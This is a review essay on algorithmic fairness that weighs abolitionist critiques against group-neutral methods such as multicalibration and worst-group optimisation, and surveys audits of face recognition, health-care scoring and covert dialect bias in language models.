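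Hampton even cites with approval the best-known reply, *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019). Abebe and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They agree, for example, that an algorithm for equalizing college admissions might become a substitute for improving high schools in poor neighborhoods. They then describe four roles computing could play in deeper change, without claiming that it can solve social problems alone.

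The role most relevant to abolition is rebuttal, in which computer scientists show that a technical fix will fail. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the paper, had helped prove the theorem about unavoidable trade-offs in risk scores. The paper presents this kind of result as a limit on a whole category of technology, so a government that wants to remove every disparity has to do something other than buy better software.

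In the diagnostic role, researchers measure a problem without claiming to solve it. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face analysis performed worse on women and people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements to their products, while further research and campaigning led some governments to restrict or ban face recognition. The companies' response fits Hampton's fear that reformers keep harmful systems in use, but the bans don't, because the same measurements helped people who wanted the technology gone.

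Abebe and colleagues call the third role formalizing. A programmer has to specify exactly what a system should predict, which gives other people something definite to dispute. For example, some pretrial tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. The law is concerned with defendants who flee or hurt someone, but many people miss court because they have no transport or are confused about the date. Treating both groups as a "risk" makes ordinary defendants look dangerous, and critics can object more easily once the definition is explicit.

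The fourth role is to use technology to draw attention to an older problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about poverty, but it probably reached more readers because it is also about algorithms.

Abebe and colleagues acknowledge several risks and limits, all of which Hampton could accept. A measurement can become a target. For example, US regulators treat it as strong evidence of discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of another group's rate, and some practitioners now aim for 80% and overlook other kinds of discrimination. Readers drawn in by the technology may never turn their attention to poverty. Abebe and colleagues also admit that measuring a problem doesn't solve it, since the extent of mass incarceration is well known but the political will to end it is still lacking.

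### Whether partial improvements are worth making

A simpler reply is that people need help now. *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) argues that "some fairness is better than no fairness" and that researchers should ask whether their work increases fairness in the world. In ProPublica's data, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate would have spared 384 people a wrong medium or high score. But the system would probably also miss more people who were later arrested. Still, someone facing jail next week has good reason to care about this reduction, whatever happens to prisons in the long run.

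*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) provides a philosophical basis for this. Non-ideal theorists start from actual injustices and the complaints of the people affected, and they treat ideals as hypotheses about what might help. McFadden and Alvarez ask what fairness could mean in an unfair world, and whether total fairness has ever existed to serve as a model. Non-ideal theorists don't need such a model, because they can know that a court has wronged a particular defendant without knowing what a perfectly just society would look like.

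Abolitionists can answer that some improvements make the larger problem worse. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) takes this objection seriously but still supports gradual change. It distinguishes reformist reforms, which people design from within an existing system, from non-reformist reforms, which they design by first asking what kind of society they want. A police department that buys more accurate face recognition will make fewer false matches but gain a more powerful means of surveillance. A court that consults risk scores for fewer kinds of decision has also made a partial change, but one that leaves less for abolitionists to remove. Whether a reform weakens or strengthens a system is a factual question, and the answer could differ between systems. Hampton's claim that reform perpetuates oppression is therefore too general, and so is the claim that some fairness is always better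 than none.

### Recommending that nobody build a system

Fairness researchers can also advise against a system altogether, as Hampton, and McFadden and Alvarez, ask them to. Abebe and colleagues write that for some problems, the best alternative to a bad algorithm may be "no algorithm at all". McFadden and Alvarez say that very few AI researchers call for removing harmful algorithms, but Abebe and colleagues describe several cases. When US immigration authorities planned software to predict whether visa applicants would contribute to society, computing experts told them that no method could do this reliably, and the authorities later dropped the plan. A group of scholars asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. More than a hundred civil rights organizations and a growing number of technical experts opposed pretrial risk tools in their existing form or raised serious concerns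 about them.

The reasons behind such advice affect how long it lasts. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty noticed that opponents of surveillance cameras kept arguing that the cameras didn't work, which encouraged manufacturers to make better ones. The warning about visa software has the same weakness, because a more reliable method would answer it. An objection based only on unequal error rates would likewise disappear once the rates were equal. Nabil Hassein avoided the problem in 2017 by opposing police use of face recognition even if it recognized Black people perfectly. To make that argument, researchers need a view about how much power the police should have, which they can't get from comparing error rates.

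## The case for fairness research that names no group

Abolitionists think fairness researchers ask too little of themselves. Defenders of general methods question whether researchers need to name racial groups, because they think a method can protect people without naming their group. Few of them have written about naming directly, so their case has to be inferred from what they say about their methods.

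### Theorems about any group

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem about risk scores applies to Dalit and upper-caste loan applicants in India as well as to Black and white defendants in Florida. Its proof does not require either group to be Black. A mathematician could therefore object that naming Black people would mislead readers by suggesting that the result depends on something about them.

General results can also be useful for problems their authors never considered. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) takes a method that computer scientists developed to protect groups of people and uses it to correct AI models that grade other models' answers. In that paper, the "groups" are sets of cases that a grading model may grade unfairly.

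The mathematics transfers easily, but to apply a theorem about groups 0 and 1 to Indian lending, somebody still has to find out each applicant's caste, check what the repayment records mean and decide which castes to compare. An author can add an example that names groups without making the theorem less general. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) extends its results to any finite number of groups and offers Black men, white men, Black women and white women as an illustration.

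A paper with no data and no application has no harmed group to report, so generality is a good reason not to require every paper to name one. But generality does not justify leaving out Black defendants when a paper opens with COMPAS or tests its method on COMPAS data.

### Multicalibration

The technical argument is that if researchers can protect every group a computer can pick out of the data, they don't have to know in advance which ones need protecting. This is the idea behind multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* because ordinary calibration can leave people within a group badly treated.

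Suppose 100 people from one community apply for a loan. Forty have paid their rent on time for years, and 32 of these (80%) would repay the loan. Only 18 of the other 60 (30%) would. A lender that gives all 100 a score of 50% is calibrated for the community, because 50 of them would repay. But if it lends only to people who score 60% or more, it turns away all the reliable tenants.

In symbols, let xᵢ be the predicted probability for person i and p*ᵢ the true one. For a group S and a score v, let S_v be the members of S whose score is v. The predictions are calibrated on S, to within a small error α, if

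| v − average of p*ᵢ over S_v | ≤ α, for every score v

The full definition of calibration on a group S allows exceptions for a fraction α of the group. Predictions are multicalibrated on a collection of groups C, which may overlap, if they are calibrated on every S in C. If C includes the reliable tenants, the lender's score fails because the predicted value v is 0.5 and the average is 0.8.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm repairs such errors one at a time and doesn't need the community's name to do so. It looks for a group in C whose members with a certain score do better or worse than that score, and shifts their predictions by roughly the difference. Here it would raise the 40 reliable tenants from 50% to 80%. The community members still at 50% would then be the 60 with a repayment rate of 30%, so it would lower them to 30% and stop.

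The collection of groups, C, can be very large. It might include every group defined by a combination of four attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can separate, and many of these groups may have nothing to do with race. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which doubles when the number of groups rises from a thousand to a million. Unlike many other fairness criteria, multicalibration also barely reduces accuracy.

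Precision takes a lot of data, though. According to *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025), earlier efficient methods needed at least about ε⁻¹⁰ examples to reduce the error to ε, so halving the error could take a thousand times as much data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also warns that corrections for groups of only a handful of people may fit chance patterns.

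Engineers at Meta have since removed the need to list groups at all. In Tax, Haimovich and colleagues' *MCGrad* (2025), the user supplies only features, such as age or country. The software fits decision trees to these features and the current score to find regions where the score is too high or too low. It corrects the scores there and repeats the process until predictions on held-out data stop improving.

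Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with two older methods on 11 public datasets. They gave the older methods a short list of groups based on attributes such as race, gender and age, but did not give it to MCGrad. MCGrad still reduced the multicalibration error for these groups by 54% on average, compared with 51% and 36% for the older methods, although it came first on only five datasets. This is good evidence that software can protect a group without anyone specifying it.

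But MCGrad had access to the features that define the groups. If a dataset has no race column and nothing else in it reveals race, no decision tree can find the Black applicants. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) points out that no existing method could guarantee multicalibration without knowing who belongs to each group, and derives weaker guarantees using proxies for group membership. In *A CaLLM Judge*, a result called "What naming a bias is worth" shows that two error terms in the guarantee become zero if the algorithm receives a column that marks the group. The result would be the same if the column were headed "group 7", so it supports collecting group membership data rather than naming the group.

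Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models that together make more than a million predictions a second. According to Tax and colleagues, engineers adopted it partly because many of them struggled to say which groups needed protection and had no guidelines for deciding. For those engineers, the alternative to a group-neutral method (one whose guarantee doesn't depend on specifying which social groups it protects) may well have been no protection at all. But not having to specify groups could also let a company go for years without asking whom its models had been wrong about. Tax and colleagues' production results measure overall calibration and predictive performance, so they don't show how any racial group fared.

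Most researchers can name groups more easily than Meta's engineers can. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that practical experiments commonly use a fixed list of interpretable groups. Researchers who draw up such a list already have the names and could print them beside the results.

### Helping the worst-off group without knowing who is in it

Some companies have no demographic data. A speech recognition service, for example, usually doesn't ask its users about race or accent. Developers normally train the system to minimize its average error, so errors on a minority accent count for little. Users it serves badly may then leave, which shrinks their group's share of the next round of training data and makes the system worse for those who stay.

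Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed a way to break this cycle. They assume that the users belong to groups that nobody has identified. With θ for the model's settings and R_k(θ) for the average loss (a measure of error) in group k, the aim is to minimize

R_max(θ) = max over all groups k of R_k(θ)

Nobody can calculate this without knowing the groups. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore minimize something at least as large, the worst average loss that any moderate reweighting of the users could produce. Each user gets a weight w of zero or more:

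R_dro(θ) = max over w of average(w × loss), where average(w) = 1 and average((w − 1)²) ≤ r

The limit r depends only on a guess at α, the smallest group's share of the users, and equals (1/α − 1)².

For a group of 10%, r is 81. Putting all the weight on that group gives each member a weight of 10 and everyone else 0, so the average of (w − 1)² is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, well within the limit. The loss under the worst allowed reweighting is therefore at least as high as the group's own loss, whoever its members are, so a model that keeps R_dro low protects them.

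For example, an app might have to choose one setting for 100 users. Ninety want it at −1 and ten want it at 1, and each user's loss is the distance between the chosen setting and the one they want.

| Setting | Loss for the 90 | Loss for the 10 | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

Ordinary training gives −1, while Hashimoto and colleagues' method gives a setting close to 0. In practice, their method ignores losses below some threshold η and minimizes the average square of the excess. With η = 0.9, the setting −1 scores 0.1 × 1.1² = 0.121, and the setting 0 scores only 0.1² = 0.01. Moving from −1 to 0 raises the majority's loss from 0 to 1.

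Hashimoto and colleagues also tried the method on an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African American English and standard American English. Crowdworkers used the system to retype tweets in one dialect or the other, then rated it. From 1,000 responses, Hashimoto and colleagues estimated that the new method would raise median satisfaction with African American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction with standard English fell slightly. The workers didn't have to speak African American English, so this is indirect evidence about Black users. But the paper did have to name the dialect, because nobody could have checked whether the minority benefited without knowing which tweets were in African American English.

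The method's limit of 81 is far looser than the 9 that the group of 10% needs. This is a weakness because the limit also allows all the weight to fall on any 1.2% of users, such as those with the highest losses. These people may have nothing in common except that the system got them wrong. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of fairness methods for incomplete data. They argue that the "least advantaged group" might consist mainly of misclassified cases, and that improving those might not help a disadvantaged community.

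*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents a newer method with a similar limitation. The method learns its own groups from the data, and the paper proves that the results are close to those of a method that uses the real groups, as long as the learned groups resemble the real ones. A developer without demographic data can't check whether they do.

Hashimoto and colleagues say their approach is unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the minorities it implicitly defines may differ from the groups known to suffer from historical bias. Their work therefore strongly supports group-neutral methods in autocomplete or speech recognition, but supports them much less in the areas where most of the debate about naming takes place.

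### Errors that every group inherits

Both methods rely on recorded outcomes. Suppose 30% of people in each of two neighborhoods commit a drug offense, and the police arrest two thirds of the offenders in one neighborhood and one third in the other. The arrest rates are then 20% and 10%. A score that predicts these rates is perfectly calibrated for arrests, even though the same share of people offend in both neighborhoods. Adding more groups to C would not reveal the problem, because the algorithm would check them all against the same arrests.

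Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration doesn't address unfair data. They wanted to stop algorithms from adding to the discrimination already in the data. That is a reasonable division of labor, but someone still has to examine the data, and small errors can matter. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* calculates that 4% label noise could be enough for COMPAS to fail a calibration test, depending on whose outcomes are mislabeled.

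Worst-group methods can also go wrong when the data contain false records. The model's prediction for a person with a false record looks wrong, so training gives that record extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy data loosen their guarantee considerably.

Choosing multicalibration also means taking a side in the dispute over COMPAS. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend unequal error rates with an example about the weather. A forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and 20% in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of rain, both of A's dry days are false alarms and none of B's eight are. The forecaster did nothing wrong, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. By the same reasoning, a multicalibrated risk score could keep the gap in false positive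 rates that ProPublica reported. However, rain is measured the same way in both cities, while police look harder for drugs in some neighborhoods than in others. Whether the analogy holds depends on who the groups are and how institutions have treated them, which group-neutral mathematics leaves out.

A guarantee about the worst-off group also does not identify that group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) reports repeated audits of models trained on US census survey data, comparing groups by race, by sex and by both together. Worst-group accuracy is a minimum, so two models can have the same figure and fail different people. In some cases, a common fairness adjustment narrowed a gap by race or by sex but made things worse for people at some intersection of the two. The worst-off group changed in 73% of those cases. Rerunning an unadjusted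 model changed it in 58%, so much of this change is noise, but a reader who sees only the minimum cannot tell that the group changed at all.

Another of Tomar's results gives some support to researchers who work with incomplete data. Hiding race and sex labels during training changed the method that an audit recommended in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the whole audit with a different random seed changed it in 54%. But Tomar hid the labels only while training and adjusting the models, and kept them all for evaluation. The experiment therefore suggests that developers may be able to build a model with fewer labels, but not that they can find out whom it harms without them.

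The technical case is therefore an argument against requiring error rates for every racial group, because some authors can't calculate them. Those authors can still say who they suspect the system harms and that they couldn't check.

### Racial labels and reification

A different objection is that racial labels can do harm. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes describe a dilemma for designers. A system that ignores race will learn society's racial inequality and repeat it, but one that uses racial labels, even to make its results fairer, treats political categories as facts about people and so helps keep those categories in place.

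They see a cycle behind this, in which institutions assign people to races and separate them by neighborhood, school and job. The separated groups then have different opportunities, and the unequal results seem to confirm that the races were different all along. Labels can also be misused. Facebook once sorted American users by "ethnic affinity", and ProPublica found that advertisers could use this to hide housing ads from Black, Hispanic and Asian American people. But when Facebook withdrew the feature, other researchers found that advertisers could discriminate without it.

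Benthall and Haynes propose to break the cycle by looking for segregation directly.

1. For each neighborhood, add up residents' data on physical appearance, social class and national origin.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the combination of these features on which neighborhoods differ most.
3. Score each person on that combination and divide people into groups at a cut-off.
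4. Use these groups as the protected attribute A in an ordinary fairness method.

A second version replaces neighborhoods with pairs of people who know each other. Either version could adapt as segregation changes and might reveal a segregated group that no census lists.

Benthall and Haynes didn't build or test the system, and it would have drawbacks. It avoids a race column by collecting data on appearance, perhaps from photographs, which many people would find no less intrusive. The combination it finds might reflect income more than race. Benthall and Haynes suggest checking this against recorded racial labels, so someone would still have to collect them.

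A Dutch case shows that an audit can detect unequal treatment without demographic labels. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applied a clustering tool to an algorithm that DUO, the student finance agency, used to profile students. The tool had no demographic data, but it found clusters of students whom the algorithm had treated unequally, typically those in vocational education and living close to their parents. Aggregate figures from Statistics Netherlands then linked both traits to a non-European migration background. Without those figures, the public would have learned only that the algorithm disadvantaged vocational students who lived near their parents, and might not have considered that serious.

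The reification argument applies most clearly to labels inside a system that makes decisions. It also has some force against papers, because an author who reports only that Black defendants have a higher rearrest rate may encourage readers to see this as a racial trait. It comes closer than the other arguments on this side to an objection to naming in any paper. But the remedy is to say more. Benthall and Haynes want every racial label in a dataset to come with a note on who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. Their own paper is explicitly about Black Americans, and they criticize computer scientists for writing about "generic protected classes", so they are unlikely to want authors to return to terms like "group 1".

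### Other groups and other countries

People who favor naming groups might still worry about which ones researchers choose. If the standard example is always anti-Black racism in the United States, researchers may neglect Indigenous people, Dalits or migrants in Europe, or force them into American categories. Benthall and Haynes cite research showing that Latin American countries with a history of slavery commonly use a Black category, while countries without that history classify people more by whether they are Indigenous. An audit of DUO's algorithm that compared only Black and white students could have overlooked many students with a non-European background.

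Watson-Daniels defends the focus on anti-Black racism in the United States by arguing that reforms won for Black Americans later benefited other groups. A court or legislature can extend a principle from one group to another, but measurements don't carry over this way. An engineer who fixes a speech recognizer's errors on African American English still has to test it on Chicano English.

The fear of crowding out is harder to assess, because that would require measuring how attention to one group affects attention to others. Silva and Oduro found that fewer than 2% of the AI ethics abstracts they examined named Black communities. Such rare mentions are unlikely to have crowded out caste, so the fear looks exaggerated as far as naming goes. American examples could still dominate in other ways, such as through the datasets that researchers reuse.

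This is an objection to choosing the same group every time. An author who writes "Dalit applicants" instead of "a protected attribute" meets the critics' demand as fully as one who writes "Black defendants". A conference that wanted a naming rule could let authors choose the group and exempt papers that have neither data nor a motivating case. If it prescribed US Census categories instead, a paper on the Dutch students could comply without identifying them.

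## What happens when groups are named: evidence from audits, models and readers

A naming rule would be worth adopting only if naming groups changes what people do. Watson-Daniels thinks it can, because racism is hard to fix while race-neutral language hides it. Silva and Oduro warn that researchers can name anti-Blackness without making Black people better off. Audits of commercial software, tests of language models and experiments on readers provide some evidence, but very little of it compares naming a group with not naming it.

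### The companies that Gender Shades named

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. They grouped the people in the photographs by gender and by skin type, as rated by a dermatologist. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, all three products had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women, between 20.8% and 34.7%. On lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was 0.0% and IBM's was 0.3%.

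Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups each product served worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
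|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates fell too, so they didn't close the gap by making the software worse for other people. In its own test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% in their follow-up audit. IBM's figure was lower because IBM counted only the guesses its software made with more than 99% confidence.

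The named companies ended up with smaller gaps than Amazon and Kairos, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved as well. Raji and Buolamwini also did not pick them at random. They added Amazon after learning that it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

Amazon and Kairos could also read that this kind of software failed on darker-skinned women, but the audit had published names and error rates only for the other three companies. The comparison is therefore evidence about naming companies. It can't show whether naming darker-skinned women made a difference, because no company received results that left out this group.

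Still, engineers could hardly have made these repairs without knowing which group to help. The companies' statements suggested they had trained their software on more varied data. If the audit had reported only that accuracy depended on "a protected attribute", the engineers would not have known whose photographs to collect. But Buolamwini and Gebru measured skin type, not race, and a developer could act on their results without any account of racism.

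### Repairs that stopped at the audited task

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had named, in October 2019. The test used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. The gap in accuracy at guessing gender between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon had released a new version after the second audit named it. The celebrity photographs may be easier to classify than those used earlier, so the size of Amazon's improvement is uncertain, but the improvement fits the pattern of companies acting once an audit names them.

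Microsoft and Amazon did much worse at guessing age, with gaps of about 29 points, and were again least accurate for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. This is plausible, but age is also harder to guess. Even with an allowance of eight years, Microsoft was right only 74% of the time and Amazon 58%. Clarifai had a smaller age gap of 11 points, although nobody had audited it before. Without earlier figures for age, we cannot tell whether Microsoft and Amazon had neglected that task or had made less progress on it.

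Other tests found that the problem persisted after the first fixes. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white ones. A later test measured whether software could detect a face at all in photographs with added blur, noise or weather effects, and found a much smaller difference. VentureBeat's *Bias persists in face detection systems from Amazon, Microsoft, and Google* gives error rates of 8.5% for lighter skin and 9.7% for darker skin.

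An audit can also lead a company to withdraw a product, which is what some critics of reform would prefer. Twitter once used software to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. Outside researchers and Twitter's own staff confirmed that it favored white faces, and the company stopped using it for most previews, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts. In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would pause sales of the technology to the police. Campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* in letters to companies and regulators, but these announcements followed mass protests against racism, so they can't be attributed to the audits alone.

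### Finding the cause in a health-care algorithm

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a health-care algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. They traced the problem to what the software predicted, so more photographs would not have fixed it. Hospitals used its scores to choose patients for extra care, but it had learned to predict the cost of a patient's treatment as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

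In an invented example, two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and treatment costs $8,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments, so the cost is only $5,000. Software that ranks patients' need by predicted cost will rank the second patient lower, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. This happened to Black patients on a large scale, because American health care has spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients could have found nothing wrong.

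Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to change the software's target so that it included patients' health as well as cost, which greatly reduced the bias. In their paper, they named Black patients and the cause of the harm, but not the manufacturer, which journalists later identified. A company can therefore cooperate without researchers publishing its name, although we can't tell from a single case how often that happens. Here the cause was more useful to engineers than the name of the group alone, because they could use it to work out which part of the software to change.

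This cause was also fairly easy to act on. The software's developers could replace one target with another without settling why the health system had spent less on Black patients. A structural account of race would also include an explanation for the lower spending, but the repair didn't depend on it.

### Bias that remains when nobody mentions race

Developers have trained language models to be careful when someone mentions race. The research shows that a system can appear unbiased when someone names a group and still treat that group's members badly when nobody names it. This is only an analogy for how authors write about race, since a paper's wording matters through what its human readers do.

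Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English or standard American English. In the stricter version of the test, the two texts meant the same thing. One might begin "I be so happy when I wake up", and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers then measured how likely a model was to describe the speaker with a particular adjective. For an adjective x, the measure is essentially

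score(x) = average over text pairs of log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard American English)]

If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first text and 1% after the second, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero would mean that dialect made no difference on average.

The adjectives the models linked most strongly with African American English resembled the stereotypes Americans held about Black people in the 1930s. For three of the older models, the top five included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder cases, chose the death penalty for them more often. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard English could not explain the results.

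When they asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were far more favorable. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Their strongest associations were all positive when the question mentioned African Americans and all negative when only the dialect suggested race. An audit that only asked about Black people by name would have missed the negative associations. Naming the group in a test can therefore hide bias, although the report on the test still has to say whom the bias affects.

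### Retests on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found a similar contrast in 19 models, including GPT-5. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts that differed only in dialect. On average, they called the African American English version professional 77 percentage points less often and its author hireable 31 points less often. Every model showed both gaps.

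In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with distinctively Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points, but 18 of the 19 also rated them as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the kind of hiring bias that auditors look for and left other biases in place. Raji and colleagues suspected something similar about face analysis, though no one observed the developers making this choice in either case.

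Some of the dialect gap may reflect workplace conventions, since rating a text as informal is not necessarily a judgment about its writer. The gap in hireability is harder to explain this way. Törnberg's team also wrote the dialect versions from a list of grammatical features, so those features may have been more frequent than in everyday speech or writing. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends this research to other varieties of English, including Nigerian, to examine whether models respond to race, to a dialect's low prestige or to both.

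Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, come closer to testing what a label does. They asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness, and told the models each tweet's dialect in some tests but not in others. The label made little difference overall when a model rated one tweet at a time, but it widened the gap between the two tweets' ratings for two of the three models when they compared the tweets directly.

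Kondapally and colleagues regard this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' results, but the two studies tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked the model about African Americans without showing it any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues showed it the dialect and the label together. Their label also named the dialect rather than its speakers. Together, the studies suggest that the effect of a label depends on the task, which is a reason to test models with and without one. They give little support to any general claim that mentioning race makes a model fairer.

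The training data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research showing that the filters developers use to clean it remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up less than 0.2% of documents in major datasets. Training a model to speak politely about Black people would not correct this underrepresentation.

### Models that treat "black" as only a color

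In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model to find out why its answers can differ so much. They compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one before and one after alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. With an explicit prompt, they asked how far the model agreed that "black" was related to, say, a revolver. With an implicit prompt, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with "revolver" and "wallet".

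| Share of biased answers, Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | About 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | About 50% |

To find out how a smaller version of the model represented the two words, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another. They took the values for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or color. They then calculated

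race-blind score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

The score was 0.188 for the aligned model, which favored the color meaning, and −0.022 for the version before alignment, which treated the color and racial meanings about equally. Sun and colleagues think that the safeguards a model learned in training aren't activated when it doesn't represent race.

The researchers tested this by making the model more likely to represent race. Training it on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to people reduced the share of biased answers to implicit prompts from 97.3% to 42.4%, and biased answers to explicit prompts also fell. Some versions of the model failed to give a clear answer more often, but these failures were much rarer when the researchers changed only the model's early layers.

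The experiment is good evidence that the model's interpretation of "black" affects its answers, but weaker evidence that alignment made the model more prejudiced against Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, but a model that links the color black with guilt may be repeating color symbolism. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, 38.5% of the aligned model's answers were biased against the Black names, which is below the 50% expected from chance. The result for the word "black" is therefore hard to apply to decisions about actual people, who are usually identified by name.

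Sun and colleagues quote Bonilla-Silva and compare the model with people who avoid mentioning race, but they warn that the comparison has limits. People can have social or strategic reasons for avoiding the subject, while the model's behavior may result from how it interprets an ambiguous word.

### Questions that require a model to notice differences

A fairness test can give a model a higher score for ignoring race. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of test questions for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. That rule is often reasonable, as in loan decisions, but a model that applies it everywhere will give wrong answers about employment law. One of the paper's own questions asks which applicants a synagogue could restrict its search to when hiring a director, and the correct answer is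 Reform Jews rather than Presbyterians.

They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. Let A be the number of times a model correctly picks the right group on the first half. The two measures are

difference awareness = A / (all questions where the groups differ)

contextual awareness = A / (A + times the model picks a group when it should treat both alike)

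Suppose a model picks the right group in 700 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 300 of 1,000 questions where they don't. It scores 0.7 on both measures. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on the first measure.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored almost perfectly on popular older tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. Telling a model to avoid bias usually made it less likely to identify real differences between groups. Models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to identify differences led them to report differences where there were none.

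Half of the tests depend on value judgments, such as whether employers should try harder to recruit Black managers, so a low score on these tests may reflect political disagreement. The factual tests don't have this problem. Wang and colleagues also combined questions about race with others about religion, gender and disability, so their scores don't show how well a model handles questions about Black people in particular. The study supports Watson-Daniels's point that ignoring race is not the same as being fair, but also shows that mentioning race everywhere would be a poor rule.

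### White readers and racial disparities

In *Racial Disparities in Incarceration Increase Acceptance of Punitive Policies*, Hetey and Eberhardt (2014) found that white voters who saw a higher share of Black prisoners were less willing to support easing a harsh sentencing law. Researchers who publish disparities usually hope for the opposite reaction. The study showed 62 white voters at a train station near San Francisco a video of prisoners' photographs, in which 25% of the prisoners were Black for some viewers and 45% for others. An experimenter then offered everyone a real petition to soften California's three-strikes law, under which a minor third offense could bring a life sentence. Of the voters who had seen fewer Black prisoners, 52% signed, compared with 27% of those who had seen more.

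Both groups of voters thought the law was too harsh, and to about the same degree, so the video had not changed their opinion of the law itself. But the sample was very small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in signing rates runs from about 1 to 48 percentage points, and one more signature in the second group would have made the result statistically insignificant by the usual standard. The video also changed people's beliefs less than one might expect. Viewers who had seen 25% Black prisoners guessed that Black people made up 53% of California's inmates, and the others guessed 61%.

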